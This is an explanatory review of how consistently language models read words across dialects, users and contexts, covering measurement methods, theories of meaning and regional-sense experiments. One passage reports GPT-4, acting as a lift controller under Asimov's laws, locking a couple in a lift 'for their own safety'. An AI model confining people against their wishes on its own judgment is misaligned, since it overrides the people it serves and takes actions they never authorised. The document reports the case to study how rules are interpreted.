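# Whether word meanings in language models stay stable across users, contexts and dialects

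## What it means for a word to keep its meaning, and how that is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People give these programs contracts, recipes, job applications and hurried messages, and the usefulness of the reply often depends on how the model interprets one ordinary word. Words change meaning between documents, trades, regions and users. The model's interpretation may change with the meaning, stay the same when it should have changed, or change for reasons unrelated to what the writer meant.

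One example in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) is a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" only for the names in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The contract therefore doesn't require the distributor to report a firm that trades under a confusingly similar name if that name is not in the exhibit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it saw only the reporting clause, where the usual meaning of "trademarks" suggests a broader duty, and got it right when it also saw the definition.

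The drafter of the reporting clause had no reason to repeat the definition, because a reader of the whole contract would already know it. Common ground is the knowledge that a writer and a reader each assume they share. Wu and Xiao attribute the error to a lack of common ground, because the model shares general usage with the drafter but not much else. A word's local meaning is the meaning or scope that one document or community gives it. A model's default reading is the interpretation it gives when nothing in the prompt (the text it receives) shows which meaning is intended.

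### Ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification and concept labels

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, called senses. In "Put it under the bonnet", for example, "bonnet" could mean a hat or part of a car. Vagueness is the lack of a clear boundary for where a word applies, even when it has only one sense. "Tall" is vague because there is no exact height at which it starts to apply, and "likely" is vague because it has no agreed probability. Asking which sense of "tall" a speaker meant would not resolve its vagueness.

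An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out details of what the writer wants. "Book a table for Friday" contains no seriously ambiguous word, but a table for two at six and a table for eight at nine both fit the instruction, and the writer wants at most one of them. Finally, a concept label is a category word that a model has to apply to cases, as when an employer asks it to sort applications into "qualified" and "not qualified". The model's decisions across cases show what meaning it gives the word. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the rule "minimize harm". A model might count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and might switch between the two readings unpredictably.

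These problems overlap in practice (most concept labels are also vague), and writers on the subject do not separate the terms this neatly. He et al. use "interpretive ambiguity" for all of them, including rules that are vague or contradict each other. The distinctions still matter because each problem has a different fix. A reader can resolve an ambiguous word by choosing a sense and a vague one by deciding where it stops applying, but resolving underspecification requires information that only the writer has. "Trademarks" in the contract is closest to underspecification, because the general concept fits well enough but the model doesn't have the list of trademarks.

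### Why "stable" cannot mean "always the same"

In Britain a biscuit is sweet and crisp, while in the United States it is a soft savoury bread. Suppose a British user and an American user each ask a model for a biscuit recipe, and each gets the kind they had in mind. The model interpreted the word differently in the two requests, and was right to do so. Changing the interpretation to match what the speaker means is called adaptation.

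If a model gives both the British and the American user the sweet recipe, it has kept the meaning of "biscuit" steady, but the American has the wrong recipe. This is an error, a reading that ignores what the speaker meant, and it happens here because the model doesn't vary its reading. Now suppose the British user gets the sweet recipe once, then gets the American one after adding a stray space to the same message. This is arbitrary variation, because nothing relevant has changed. A rule that a model must always read "biscuit" the same way would remove the arbitrary variation, but it would also prevent adaptation to what each speaker means.

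If a message gives no sign of where its writer lives, the model has no basis for choosing between meanings of "biscuit" and has to guess or ask.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turned the same idea into a formal definition. Write τ(p) for the intent behind a prompt p, and π(· | p) for the distribution of answers that a model gives to it. The model comprehends intent if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts:

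- Consistency: if τ(p₁) = τ(p₂), then π(· | p₁) = π(· | p₂).
- Sensitivity: if τ(p₁) ≠ τ(p₂), then π(· | p₁) ≠ π(· | p₂).

One traveller asks for a faster way to Terminal B, and another complains that Terminal B is far and wonders about shortcuts. Both want the same thing, so they should get the same distribution of answers. A program that gave the same sentence in reply to every prompt would have perfect consistency but no sensitivity. Requiring identical distributions is too strict for real use, as Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge, so they relax the requirement. An evaluator first decides which answers count as equivalent, such as "three" and "3", and the distributions then only need to be within some small distance of each other.

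To measure this, they wrote 24 questions that call for a numerical estimate and filled each with 12 different sets of values that changed what the user was asking, such as a different income in a tax question. They produced ten paraphrases by translating prompts through a chain of languages and back into English. They then split the variance in the answers into a share due to intent, a share due to phrasing and a residual, which add up to one. Changes of intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variance in two small Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and around 50% in three larger models (Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters).

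The experiment tested models from 2024 and 2025 on one narrow kind of task, so the percentages matter less than a measurement problem it exposed. The small models looked better than the large ones when judged only by how much of their explainable variation came from intent and how little came from phrasing. They scored well on this measure because their answers hardly changed with anything, including phrasing.

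### From answers to readings

In all of these experiments, researchers infer the model's reading of a word from the text it produces. A recipe with buttermilk and no sugar suggests the American biscuit, a question about jam filling would suggest the British one, and a reply about preheating the oven suggests neither. Kunievsky and Evans point out that a model may give a sensible answer because it identified the intended meaning or because it followed a familiar form of words to a plausible ending. A good test question therefore has a different answer under each rival reading, as with the similar name outside Exhibit A.

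An unchanged answer is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke down the score that open models give to an answer into contributions from combinations of input words. When they made a harmless change to the prompt's template, most of the large contributions reversed sign or changed greatly in size, even when the final answer stayed the same. It is debatable whether this counts as a change in meaning, but it shows that a stable answer does not prove that these contributions were stable.

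### How far people agree

We can't reasonably expect a model to show more agreement about words than people have among themselves. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much people agree in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States, half of whom judged animals and half politicians. Each person was given one target, such as "finch", and saw every possible pair of the other nine items in the set, 36 in all. For each pair, they chose the item more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They saw every pair twice, and each time they also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

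People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not choosing at random. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two strangers are as likely to disagree as to agree. But agreement on individual words ranged from 33% to 62%, and when there are only two options, the share of matching pairs in a large group cannot fall much below half. The 50% is therefore probably not a simple share of matching answers, and it is not directly comparable to the 88%.

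The main estimate comes instead from a statistical model that Marti and colleagues used to sort people into groups with similar answers. The model is weighted toward fewer groups and assumes the level of noise implied by the 88%, so two people who differ only because one of them was careless should end up in the same group. With samples of up to 100 people per word, this produced 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. They then used a formula from ecology, designed to estimate how many species a survey missed, to estimate that the whole population has between about 5 and 50 variants. They conclude that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. Because the ranges are wide, that figure is best taken as an order of magnitude.

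In a second experiment, a thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. The same kind of sorting gave similar numbers, with 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and lack feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of that disagreement may be about the meaning of "graceful" rather than "seal", as Marti and colleagues concede. Their participants were also fairly similar to one another, and a small set of comparisons probably misses finer differences.

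Participants were unaware of the disagreement. Across most of the range, they expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

*Latent Diversity* measures what people associate with a word and how they group it with others. Two speakers can differ in these ways and still use "finch" for the same birds and understand each other. *Avoiding Conflict*, an article on how speakers coordinate without sharing concepts, adds that differences in expertise bring differences in word knowledge, even among native speakers of one language. For many words, and especially for concept labels, there is therefore no single human meaning to treat as the correct answer when studying models, and researchers have to say whose meaning the model ought to follow.

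### Three measures

The simplest measure is the sense-access rate, which is the share of runs in which the answer reflects a given sense of a word. If a model receives the same message 100 times and 90 of its answers treat a biscuit as sweet, its access rate for the sweet sense is 90%. The rate depends on who or what sorts the answers, and on how answers that fit both senses or neither are counted.

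A paired-prompt test changes only the dialect, the stated user or the setting and compares the model's answers. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the two answers differ. If 200 questions appear in two versions and the answer changes on 30 of them, the flip rate is 15%. It ignores direction, so 15 changes one way and 15 the other give the same rate as 30 changes one way. It also misses any shift too small to change the answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of saying "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, a real change that leaves the flip rate at zero. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities directly when they are available.

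For concept labels the usual arrangement is a panel, of people or of models, that judges the same case. Interpreter entropy expresses the panel's disagreement in one number. It is Shannon's formula from information theory,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the panel that gave verdict i. Five judges who all say "harmful" have one share of 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so H is 0 bits. If they split 4–1, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and H = 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72. A 3–2 split gives 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97, close to the ceiling of 1 bit for a question with two possible verdicts.

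He and colleagues use this measure to test whether rewriting a rule makes its interpreters agree more. With five judges and a yes-or-no question, only those three values can occur, so one changed vote changes the score a lot. The formula also gives the same score whether the judges vote three to two for "harmful" or three to two against it, although the majority verdict is the opposite.

### The noise to measure first

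A model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. This affects comparisons between dialects. In an invented experiment, two people in England ask for help with a biscuit recipe, both meaning the sweet kind. One writes in standard British English and the other in broad Yorkshire dialect. (Studies of this sort compare a dialect with a prestige form called the standard variety, usually Standard American English.) The model treats "biscuit" as a sweet biscuit in 90 of 100 runs with the standard version and 60 of 100 with the Yorkshire one.

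To interpret the 30-point gap, the researcher needs to know how much the model's readings vary when the input stays the same. The researcher runs the standard version another 200 times, splits the runs into two halves, and finds 92 sweet readings in one and 87 in the other. This 5-point difference is unremarkable, because at a true rate of 90%, the difference between two batches of 100 runs has a standard deviation of about 4 points. At 60% it is nearer 7, so the Yorkshire version needs its own repeat. A gap of 30 points is clearly larger than this variation, but a gap of 6 would not have been.

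Counting flips between single runs would have been badly misleading here, because answers differ more between two runs of the Yorkshire version than between the two dialects. If the runs are independent, an answer to the standard version and an answer to the Yorkshire version will disagree 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), while two answers to the Yorkshire version will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

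A model's output can vary more from run to run than it does between the conditions being compared. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) is a preregistered test of whether extra context in the prompt changes the word error rate of automatic transcripts of oral-history recordings. Over the 19 recording sides, the median difference for GPT-4o was 0.6 points. A later rerun of a few selected sides, with five repetitions per condition, showed that run-to-run variation was larger than that, so one transcript per condition could not have separated the effect from chance.

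Repetition deals with only one source of noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, distinguishes repeatability, which researchers test by sending the same prompt again, from robustness, which they test by changing the prompt's wording, order or format. The Yorkshire message differs from the standard one in dialect, but also in spelling, length and number of rare words, and a model may react to any of these. To check for this, researchers can add a third version that rewords the standard English message without changing its meaning, altering about as many words as the dialect did. If the sweet reading also falls to 63% in that version, dialect explains little of the gap.

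Such sensitivity can be very large. In the most quoted result, Sclar and colleagues found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by as much as 76 points between prompts that varied only in formatting. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects other results from that period, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst phrasings for Llama-2-70B-chat, and a study of 6.5 million test instances in which paraphrasing the prompt changed the ranking of 20 models. Qin and colleagues show that changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned a correct choice into a wrong one in one case. Across 50 open models, they found less sensitivity in larger models, in models tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples.

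Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity remains in current systems. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. It concluded that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring, because rigid answer matching marked correct replies as wrong when they used synonyms. *Brittlebench* (2026), however, found that commercial frontier models lost about as much accuracy as open ones under harmless changes to the input. These findings can both be true, since a scorer can be too strict even when the model is sensitive to such changes. Older figures don't reliably show how sensitive a new model is, and a study of word meaning has to check by hand that its scorer accepts every way of expressing the sense being counted.

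Yang and colleagues applied this control to published findings. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, changed its answers on 14.9% of them. When they left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answers on 14.1%. The two rates are so close that the first is hardly evidence of any effect of gender, though it would look like gender bias without the comparison.

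A further experiment tested two Llama 3.1 models with four kinds of change to descriptions of patients and three yes-or-no questions about care, giving 24 combinations of model, change and question. Fourteen of the 24 effects exceeded the noise from repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase used for comparison must also change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. The smaller model's answer about managing at home flipped in 6% of cases when paraphrasing changed 5% of the text, and in 14% when it changed 60%.

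Some changes to a prompt affect a model more than paraphrasing does. In a test of two Qwen3 models on biographies of professors and nurses, Yang and colleagues found that changing a person's gender to female moved the models towards "nurse" much more than paraphrasing did, although the final answer rarely changed. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result. Rewording the prompt moved scores by up to 13.3 points, but changing the design of the simulated participant moved them further in all four combinations of model and study tested.

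The paraphrase control has two limitations. First, a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which inflates the baseline and can hide a real effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their medical samples were small. Second, the control tests only what causes the errors, and the Yorkshire writer would still get the wrong recipe four times in ten if the cause were the model's general sensitivity to wording. Kunievsky and Evans observe that sensitivity to phrasing often goes along with dialect and education, and so can put whole groups at a disadvantage even if the model doesn't react specifically to the group.

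### Consistent and wrong

A model that read "biscuit" as sweet in all 100 runs for a user in Alabama would show no flips and no entropy, even though it was wrong every time. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge the same limitation in their own index, which is higher for more consistent models. A model trained only on economic data from 2020 could give the same outdated answer to every phrasing of a question about 2023, and by their definition it would have understood the question.

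Wu and Xiao found many errors of this kind. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, questions whose answers depended on invented local vocabularies, and withheld the definitions. It got 229 wrong. When they asked each of those questions ten more times, the model repeated the same mistake all ten times on 93 of them, and a majority vote over the ten answers was still wrong on 142. Agreement between differently worded prompts is no more reliable a guide to correctness. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a study of models that label text for social scientists, reports that some prompts with low accuracy agreed with other prompts on up to 71% of the labels.

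Repeated runs and paraphrases show how much a model's reading of a word varies. To check whether a reading is correct, someone has to know what the writer meant, from the definition in the exhibit, from how the dialect uses the word, or by asking the writer.

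## What theories of meaning predict

Philosophers and psychologists developed theories of meaning for human speakers. Three of these theories, the externalist, use-based and common-ground accounts, lead to different expectations about how a language model will interpret a word and which interpretation is correct.

### Reference through a community

Externalism is the view that a word's reference (the things it picks out in the world) depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam argued for it in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like H₂O and which the inhabitants call "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An Earth speaker and his double on Twin Earth could have shared every belief and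 sensation, yet the Earth speaker's "water" referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both. "Elm" still referred to elms when he used it, because he relied on other people who knew the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, many people wear gold rings but only a few can test whether the metal is gold, and the rest of the community relies on them. Some words, such as "chair", don't depend on experts in this way.

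Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply to language models the idea that a name's history of use can determine whom it refers to. They imagine a student, Luke, who texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and some ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but his claim is still about Peano, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. All Luke has read about Peano is one false sentence, so the name must be linked to Peano by a history of use that goes back to him, not by what Luke knows. A model that learned from the same sentence received text with the same history, so its lack of contact with the world isn't enough to show that its words don't refer. Mandelkern and Linzen think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community, and they leave that question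 open.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism does not show that reference is possible without intentions. A speaker can know nothing about Peano and still intend to refer to him, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that he lacks this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They argue that the only plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does, which we readily attribute to children, but they don't claim that models have this intention.

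One of their footnotes is more relevant to the stability of meanings. A model learns from the text of many communities and may belong to all of them, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. They think the same is true of people, on a smaller scale. So when a model writes "bonnet" unprompted, there may be no fact about which community's word it is using. But when a mechanic in Leeds writes "bonnet", the word refers to part of a car, whatever mixture of text the model learned from. On the externalist account, the correct reading depends on the writer's community, including its experts where it has them. This helps less with a word like "harmful", because there are no experts on harm whom everyone defers to.

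If communities fix meanings, models can change meanings by adding to what communities read. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, call this recursive semantic normalization, in which people adopt and reuse a model's phrasing and institutions keep it, until it helps set the pattern of use. They cite an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. As they acknowledge, such figures measure who produces text, not what words mean, and their own argument is conceptual. If they are right, a model's misreading of a word could become correct once enough people adopt it.

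### Meaning as a pattern of use

On a use-based account, a word's meaning comes from how people use it, including the words it occurs with and the inferences they draw from it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Piantadosi and Hill's version, in which a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Even people don't ground concepts such as "justice", "prime number" or "quark" directly in perception, and a model can learn the relations between such concepts from text.

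If a model learns meaning from patterns of use, it should by default read a word in the sense most common in its training text. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that every model is a model of some variety of language, which they define as a population of texts sharing a social background, a setting or a period. This holds even when nobody knows which variety the training text represents, and developers usually describe it only in general terms. Grieve and colleagues expect a model to process a group's language less accurately when its training text contains little of it. They infer this from how models learn, as part of a theoretical framework, rather than measuring it.

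The majority sense is the one most common among uses of the word, and the group that writes most of the text may not supply most of those uses. Americans usually call the car part a hood, so they may write "bonnet" less often than British writers do. Suppose Americans write 80% of the training text and British writers the rest, but Americans use "bonnet" only a quarter as often per word. Each group then supplies half of the occurrences. If nine in ten American uses and two in ten British ones mean a hat, the hat sense accounts for only 55% of the total. A default reading might instead come from later training. Grieve and colleagues point out that OpenAI adapted ChatGPT for a kind of dialogue much less diverse than everyday conversation.

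Use-based and externalist accounts can disagree about whether the majority reading of a word is correct. If most people who write "beech" online were describing elms, a model that learned from them would probably describe an elm when asked about beeches. On a use-based account, the word would have at least begun to mean elm, whereas Putnam, an externalist, would call this usage a common mistake that any botanist could correct.

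### What writers leave out

Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, observe that people shape what they say for particular listeners and don't expect just anyone to understand it. Listeners rely on what Clark and Murphy call the design assumption, which is that the speaker has good reason to think this listener can find the one intended meaning from their common ground. So if Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre, who met several, he takes her to mean the only one she knows about.

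In one experiment, a researcher showed students at Stanford a photograph of President Reagan beside his budget director, David Stockman, who was much less well known. When he said "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. When he said "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 thought he meant Reagan. The students interpreted "this man" differently because they considered what the researcher expected them to know.

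People use the same reasoning to work out meanings that no dictionary lists. Most people who read that a photographer asked a man to "do a Napoleon" understood that he should tuck a hand inside his coat. Clark invented Nancy King, so nobody could interpret "do a Nancy King to the salad" until they had read a suitable story about her. When the story didn't make one meaning clear, they rejected the sentence without interpreting it. Several of these experiments were unpublished when Clark and Murphy described them. A preprint on children in India, *The integration of communal lexicons in communication*, still finds limited evidence that people's word choices depend on which words they expect a community to share.

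Clark and Murphy list three sources of common ground: membership of the same community, shared experiences, and what two people have already said to each other. A model that receives only text has the conversation so far and whatever it learned about the writer's community in training, but it has no shared experiences with the writer. It should therefore make errors where the writer relied on insider knowledge, however well it has learned general usage. The "Trademarks" error in Wu and Xiao's contract was of this kind, since more British or American training text would not have supplied the contents of Exhibit A. This suggests a way to distinguish the two kinds of error. An error that comes from the mixture of training text should become rarer when developers change the mixture, and one that comes from missing common ground should disappear when the user supplies the missing information.

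Some unstated assumptions are harder to write down. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models' advice with the top-voted comments in an online forum, where members go straight from identifying abuse to telling the person to leave. They don't argue for the standards behind this advice because everyone there treats those standards as obvious. The models consistently stop short of telling the person to leave. They may have missed the unspoken standards, as the common-ground account predicts. But developers may also have trained them to be cautious with strangers, in which case their caution doesn't indicate a misunderstanding.

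### Choosing a sense for an unknown writer

A small calculation shows how a model that knows both senses of "bonnet" perfectly well can still fail most of its British users. The figures are invented, although researchers have also tested real models on this word. Suppose that 80% of the people who send a message containing "bonnet" are American and 20% are British. The word means a hat with probability 0.9 if the writer is American and 0.2 if the writer is British. For an unknown writer,

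P(hat) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

A model that always picks the more likely sense will interpret "bonnet" as a hat in every message. It will be wrong 24% of the time overall, but 10% of the time for Americans and 80% of the time for Britons.

Now suppose that the message also contains a cue, such as the spelling "colour", that is ten times likelier from a British writer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the writer is British rise from 1:4 to 10:4, which is a probability of about 0.71. Then

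P(hat | cue) ≈ 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.2 ≈ 0.40,

and the model switches to the car part. Any cue more than about 5.3 times likelier from a British writer would have the same effect, and a weaker one would change nothing in the answer. The switch is adaptation, and it makes the model right more often than if it had ignored the cue. But it now has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 24% before the cue, and it misreads nine in ten of the Americans who happen to spell "colour" with a "u".

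The model could instead choose each sense in proportion to its probability of being correct, giving "hat" in 76% of its answers when there is no cue. Britons would then get the correct sense 34% of the time instead of 20%, but the overall error rate would rise from 24% to 36%, and the same message would produce different answers on different runs.

The calculation assumes that there are only two groups and two senses, and that the 80% and 20% describe the people who send this message rather than all users. It also assumes that the spelling is informative only because it indicates nationality. A mention of engine oil would work differently because it points to the car part whoever wrote it. Finally, the calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally bad and that the model must choose a sense without asking. If it can ask, asking is worthwhile without the spelling cue when a question is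 less than 24% as bad as a wrong reading, and with the cue when it is less than 40% as bad.

A real model has no data on how many of its users speak each dialect, and may in effect take the proportions from its training text. If 95% of the relevant text is American, P(hat) starts at about 0.87 and the same cue lowers it only to 0.66, so the model still chooses the "hat" sense. Two models that follow the same rule could therefore choose different senses for the same message.

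### Whether to reduce the variation

Each writer of "bonnet" had one sense in mind, but a contested word may have several readings that reasonable people would defend. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to models that produce a single interpretation of such a word in a way that bypasses how people negotiate, contest and justify meaning. They call this ambiguity collapse. Their use of "ambiguity" includes vagueness but excludes words with one clearly correct sense in context, so the argument does not apply to the mechanic's "bonnet".

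They describe harms at three levels:

- **Process:** people lose the chance to work out a meaning for themselves or to argue over it. In an insurance case, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". A judge would ordinarily compare definitions and defend a choice in public.
- **Output:** people act on a narrowed or distorted version of the concept. A manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicant may get a name without learning whether the model favoured productivity or leadership.
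- **Ecosystem:** many such choices together change the shared vocabulary. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", its reading becomes part of the dataset, and later studies treat it as the truth.

People and institutions also routinely settle ambiguous words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model applies its tendencies across a huge number of users, who often take its confident reply as final and usually have no procedure for appeal. They concede that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and consider this a problem only when it leads to one of the harms. They support the argument with examples rather than measurements, so it doesn't establish how common or serious the harms are.

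Lawyers have long wanted legal wording to have a clear and stable meaning, so that people know in advance what a rule forbids and officials apply it equally to everyone. He and colleagues point to the American doctrine of void for vagueness, which requires a law to be clear enough to guide behaviour and prevent arbitrary enforcement, and to *stare decisis*, which requires courts to follow earlier rulings. They accept that open wording can help legislators agree and leave room for unforeseen cases. But they argue that its value depends on institutions that guard against misinterpretation, such as appeal courts, and that developers who train models on written principles have no such institutions.

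One of their examples concerns harm. They gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, the role of a lift controller bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple who seemed unaware of this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers said some time had passed, it eventually let them out, because further confinement might do more harm than good. The circumstances had changed somewhat, so the reversal was not purely arbitrary, but the couple could hardly have predicted either decision from the laws.

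After deciding which kinds of harm "harmful" covers, a reader still has to decide how serious the harm must be. Suppose a platform's model removes "harmful" posts, and a tenant writes a truthful post naming a landlord who kept her deposit. The model removes it as damaging to his reputation but leaves up a neighbour's nearly identical post about the same man. Under the legal argument, this is wrong because neither tenant could have known whether her post would be allowed. The ambiguity-collapse argument does not justify the inconsistency, because treating the two posts differently did not help anyone deliberate about harm.

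Now suppose the model removes every such post. The tenants receive equal treatment, but each removal puts a landlord's reputation ahead of a warning to other tenants, and nobody has had to justify that choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make this argument in direct reply to He and colleagues. They take disagreement among judge models about a rule as evidence that the rule leaves a moral choice open, and they think unanimity could be worse because it would hide that choice.

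Much of the conflict disappears if choosing a reading and applying it are separate steps. A platform could announce that "harmful" includes damage to reputation, hear objections, and then apply that reading to everyone. Rewriting the rule, a remedy that He and colleagues tested, would define the word without giving people a chance to object. Disagreement remains over whether to define the word at all, because people who supported a ban on "harmful" posts may disagree once it explicitly covers landlords' reputations. The case for uniformity is also much weaker when the answer binds nobody else. If a parent asks whether a film would be harmful to a child, a model can describe the different kinds of harm, though its reply will be longer.

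### What theory alone cannot show

Even if externalism is right about what words refer to, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that it doesn't explain what internal organisation would let inherited reference guide a model's behaviour. A model's "elm" could refer to elms even when the model describes a beech. The use-based prediction depends on training text that outsiders usually can't inspect. The common-ground account predicts where a model will lack information, but not whether it will guess, ask for clarification or detect that anything is missing.

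Researchers also disagree about whether models understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing specialists agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes Pavlick's view that studies of models' internal representations should settle the question.

The "bonnet" calculation likewise gives the best choice for a model with certain information, but no theory guarantees that a real model will make that choice. A model might correctly explain the British sense when asked for a definition, then fail to use the spelling "colour" as a clue and recommend a milliner to the mechanic. Only a paired-prompt test can show whether a model makes this mistake.

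## Experiments on dialect words and regional senses

A speaker of Indian English may call an aubergine a "brinjal", a word that American English lacks. If a model has never learned the word, its interpretation will be a guess. With a shared word such as "bonnet" (a hat or the hood of a car), a model may have learned both senses and still use the wrong one. Testing single words separates the effect of vocabulary from that of grammar. Rewriting whole questions in dialect changes both, and *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that this also lowers accuracy.

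### Regional senses in human writing

Regional differences in word meaning are large enough to measure in people's own writing. Kulkarni, Perozzi and Skiena (2015), in *Freshman or Fresher?*, built a method called GEODIST that represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. A word's list for each region is a list shared by all regions plus a correction for that region. The distance between a word's British and American lists measures how differently the two countries use it.

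To find out how much distance would arise by chance, Kulkarni and colleagues shuffled the region labels on the texts, learned the lists again and repeated this many times. In tweets from the United States and India, "test" had a distance of 0.572, compared with about 0.03 to 0.06 after shuffling. Americans almost always used it to mean an exam, while Indians also used it to mean a five-day cricket match. In books, "schedule" differed between the United States and Britain because in Britain it can also mean an addendum to a document. "Hand" showed no real difference between American states.

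GEODIST measures the contexts a word appears in, which are not quite the same as its meaning. "Main" and "hum" stood out in India partly because they are also Hindi words for "I" and "we", and "buffalo" stood out in New York because people there write about the city of that name. *DialectGram* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on 341 words that Wikipedia lists as having different British and American meanings, mixed with 341 other words. Its version of GEODIST classified 64% of the held-out words correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, and missed "pants". The paper's own method, which separates a word's senses explicitly, reached 67%, or four more words out of 171. The paper's table of examples swaps the British and American senses of "lift" and "football". Regional senses can be detected in text, but for many words the signal is weak.

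### Telling the model where the user is from

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested whether a model uses a user's stated nationality to choose a word's sense. They preregistered the design and analysis. The user first claimed to be either a British English speaker studying at King's College London or an American English speaker studying at the City University of New York. The user then gave the model one of 36 words, such as "bonnet" or "gas", and the model replied with an associated word. If it replied "hat" to "bonnet", the researchers counted that as the American sense. They ran each item 1,000 times.

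In a companion test, the user gave the model a definition, such as one for a home that takes up part of one floor of a building, and the researchers recorded whether the model called the home an "apartment" or a "flat".

| Share of American answers | User says they are American | User says they are British |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of a word, ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Sense of a word, Vicuna | 0.62 | 0.33 |
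| Choice of word, ChatGPT | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Choice of word, Vicuna | 0.88 | 0.65 |

These results are now history. The ChatGPT version dates from December 2022, and Vicuna is an open model from 2023 with 13 billion parameters.

All four differences are statistically significant and go in the right direction, but ChatGPT adapted very little. Even when users had said they were American, it gave the American sense in fewer than half of its answers. It also offered American words to British users 91% of the time. Unlike in the "bonnet" calculation, the user's nationality was given, so uncertainty about it can't explain these errors.

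The averages also don't show whether ChatGPT's interpretation of each word varied between runs or stayed fixed. A figure of 0.36 could mean that it took every word in the American sense about a third of the time, or that it always took 13 of the 36 words that way and never the others. A thousand runs give a precise rate for these 36 words, but they don't make the words more representative of English.

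It is also unclear how much the models inferred about the user. Cai and colleagues suggest that a mention of American English or New York may simply make words with American associations more likely later in the conversation. That would produce the same scores without the models inferring what this user means by "bonnet". In an earlier experiment with people, British listeners favoured American meanings more often when they heard the words in an American accent, so they did not need to be told that the speaker was American.

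No one seems to have published a repeat of the "bonnet" test on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), compares the 50-word answers models give when asked simply for English with those they give when asked for British English. The models mostly defaulted to American English. Asking for British English moved the answers towards British usage but often left much American usage, particularly on the more formal questions. This fits the "apartment" result, but it concerns the words that models write, so it is still unknown whether a current model would take a British user's "bonnet" to mean a hat.

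### Words that exist only in a dialect

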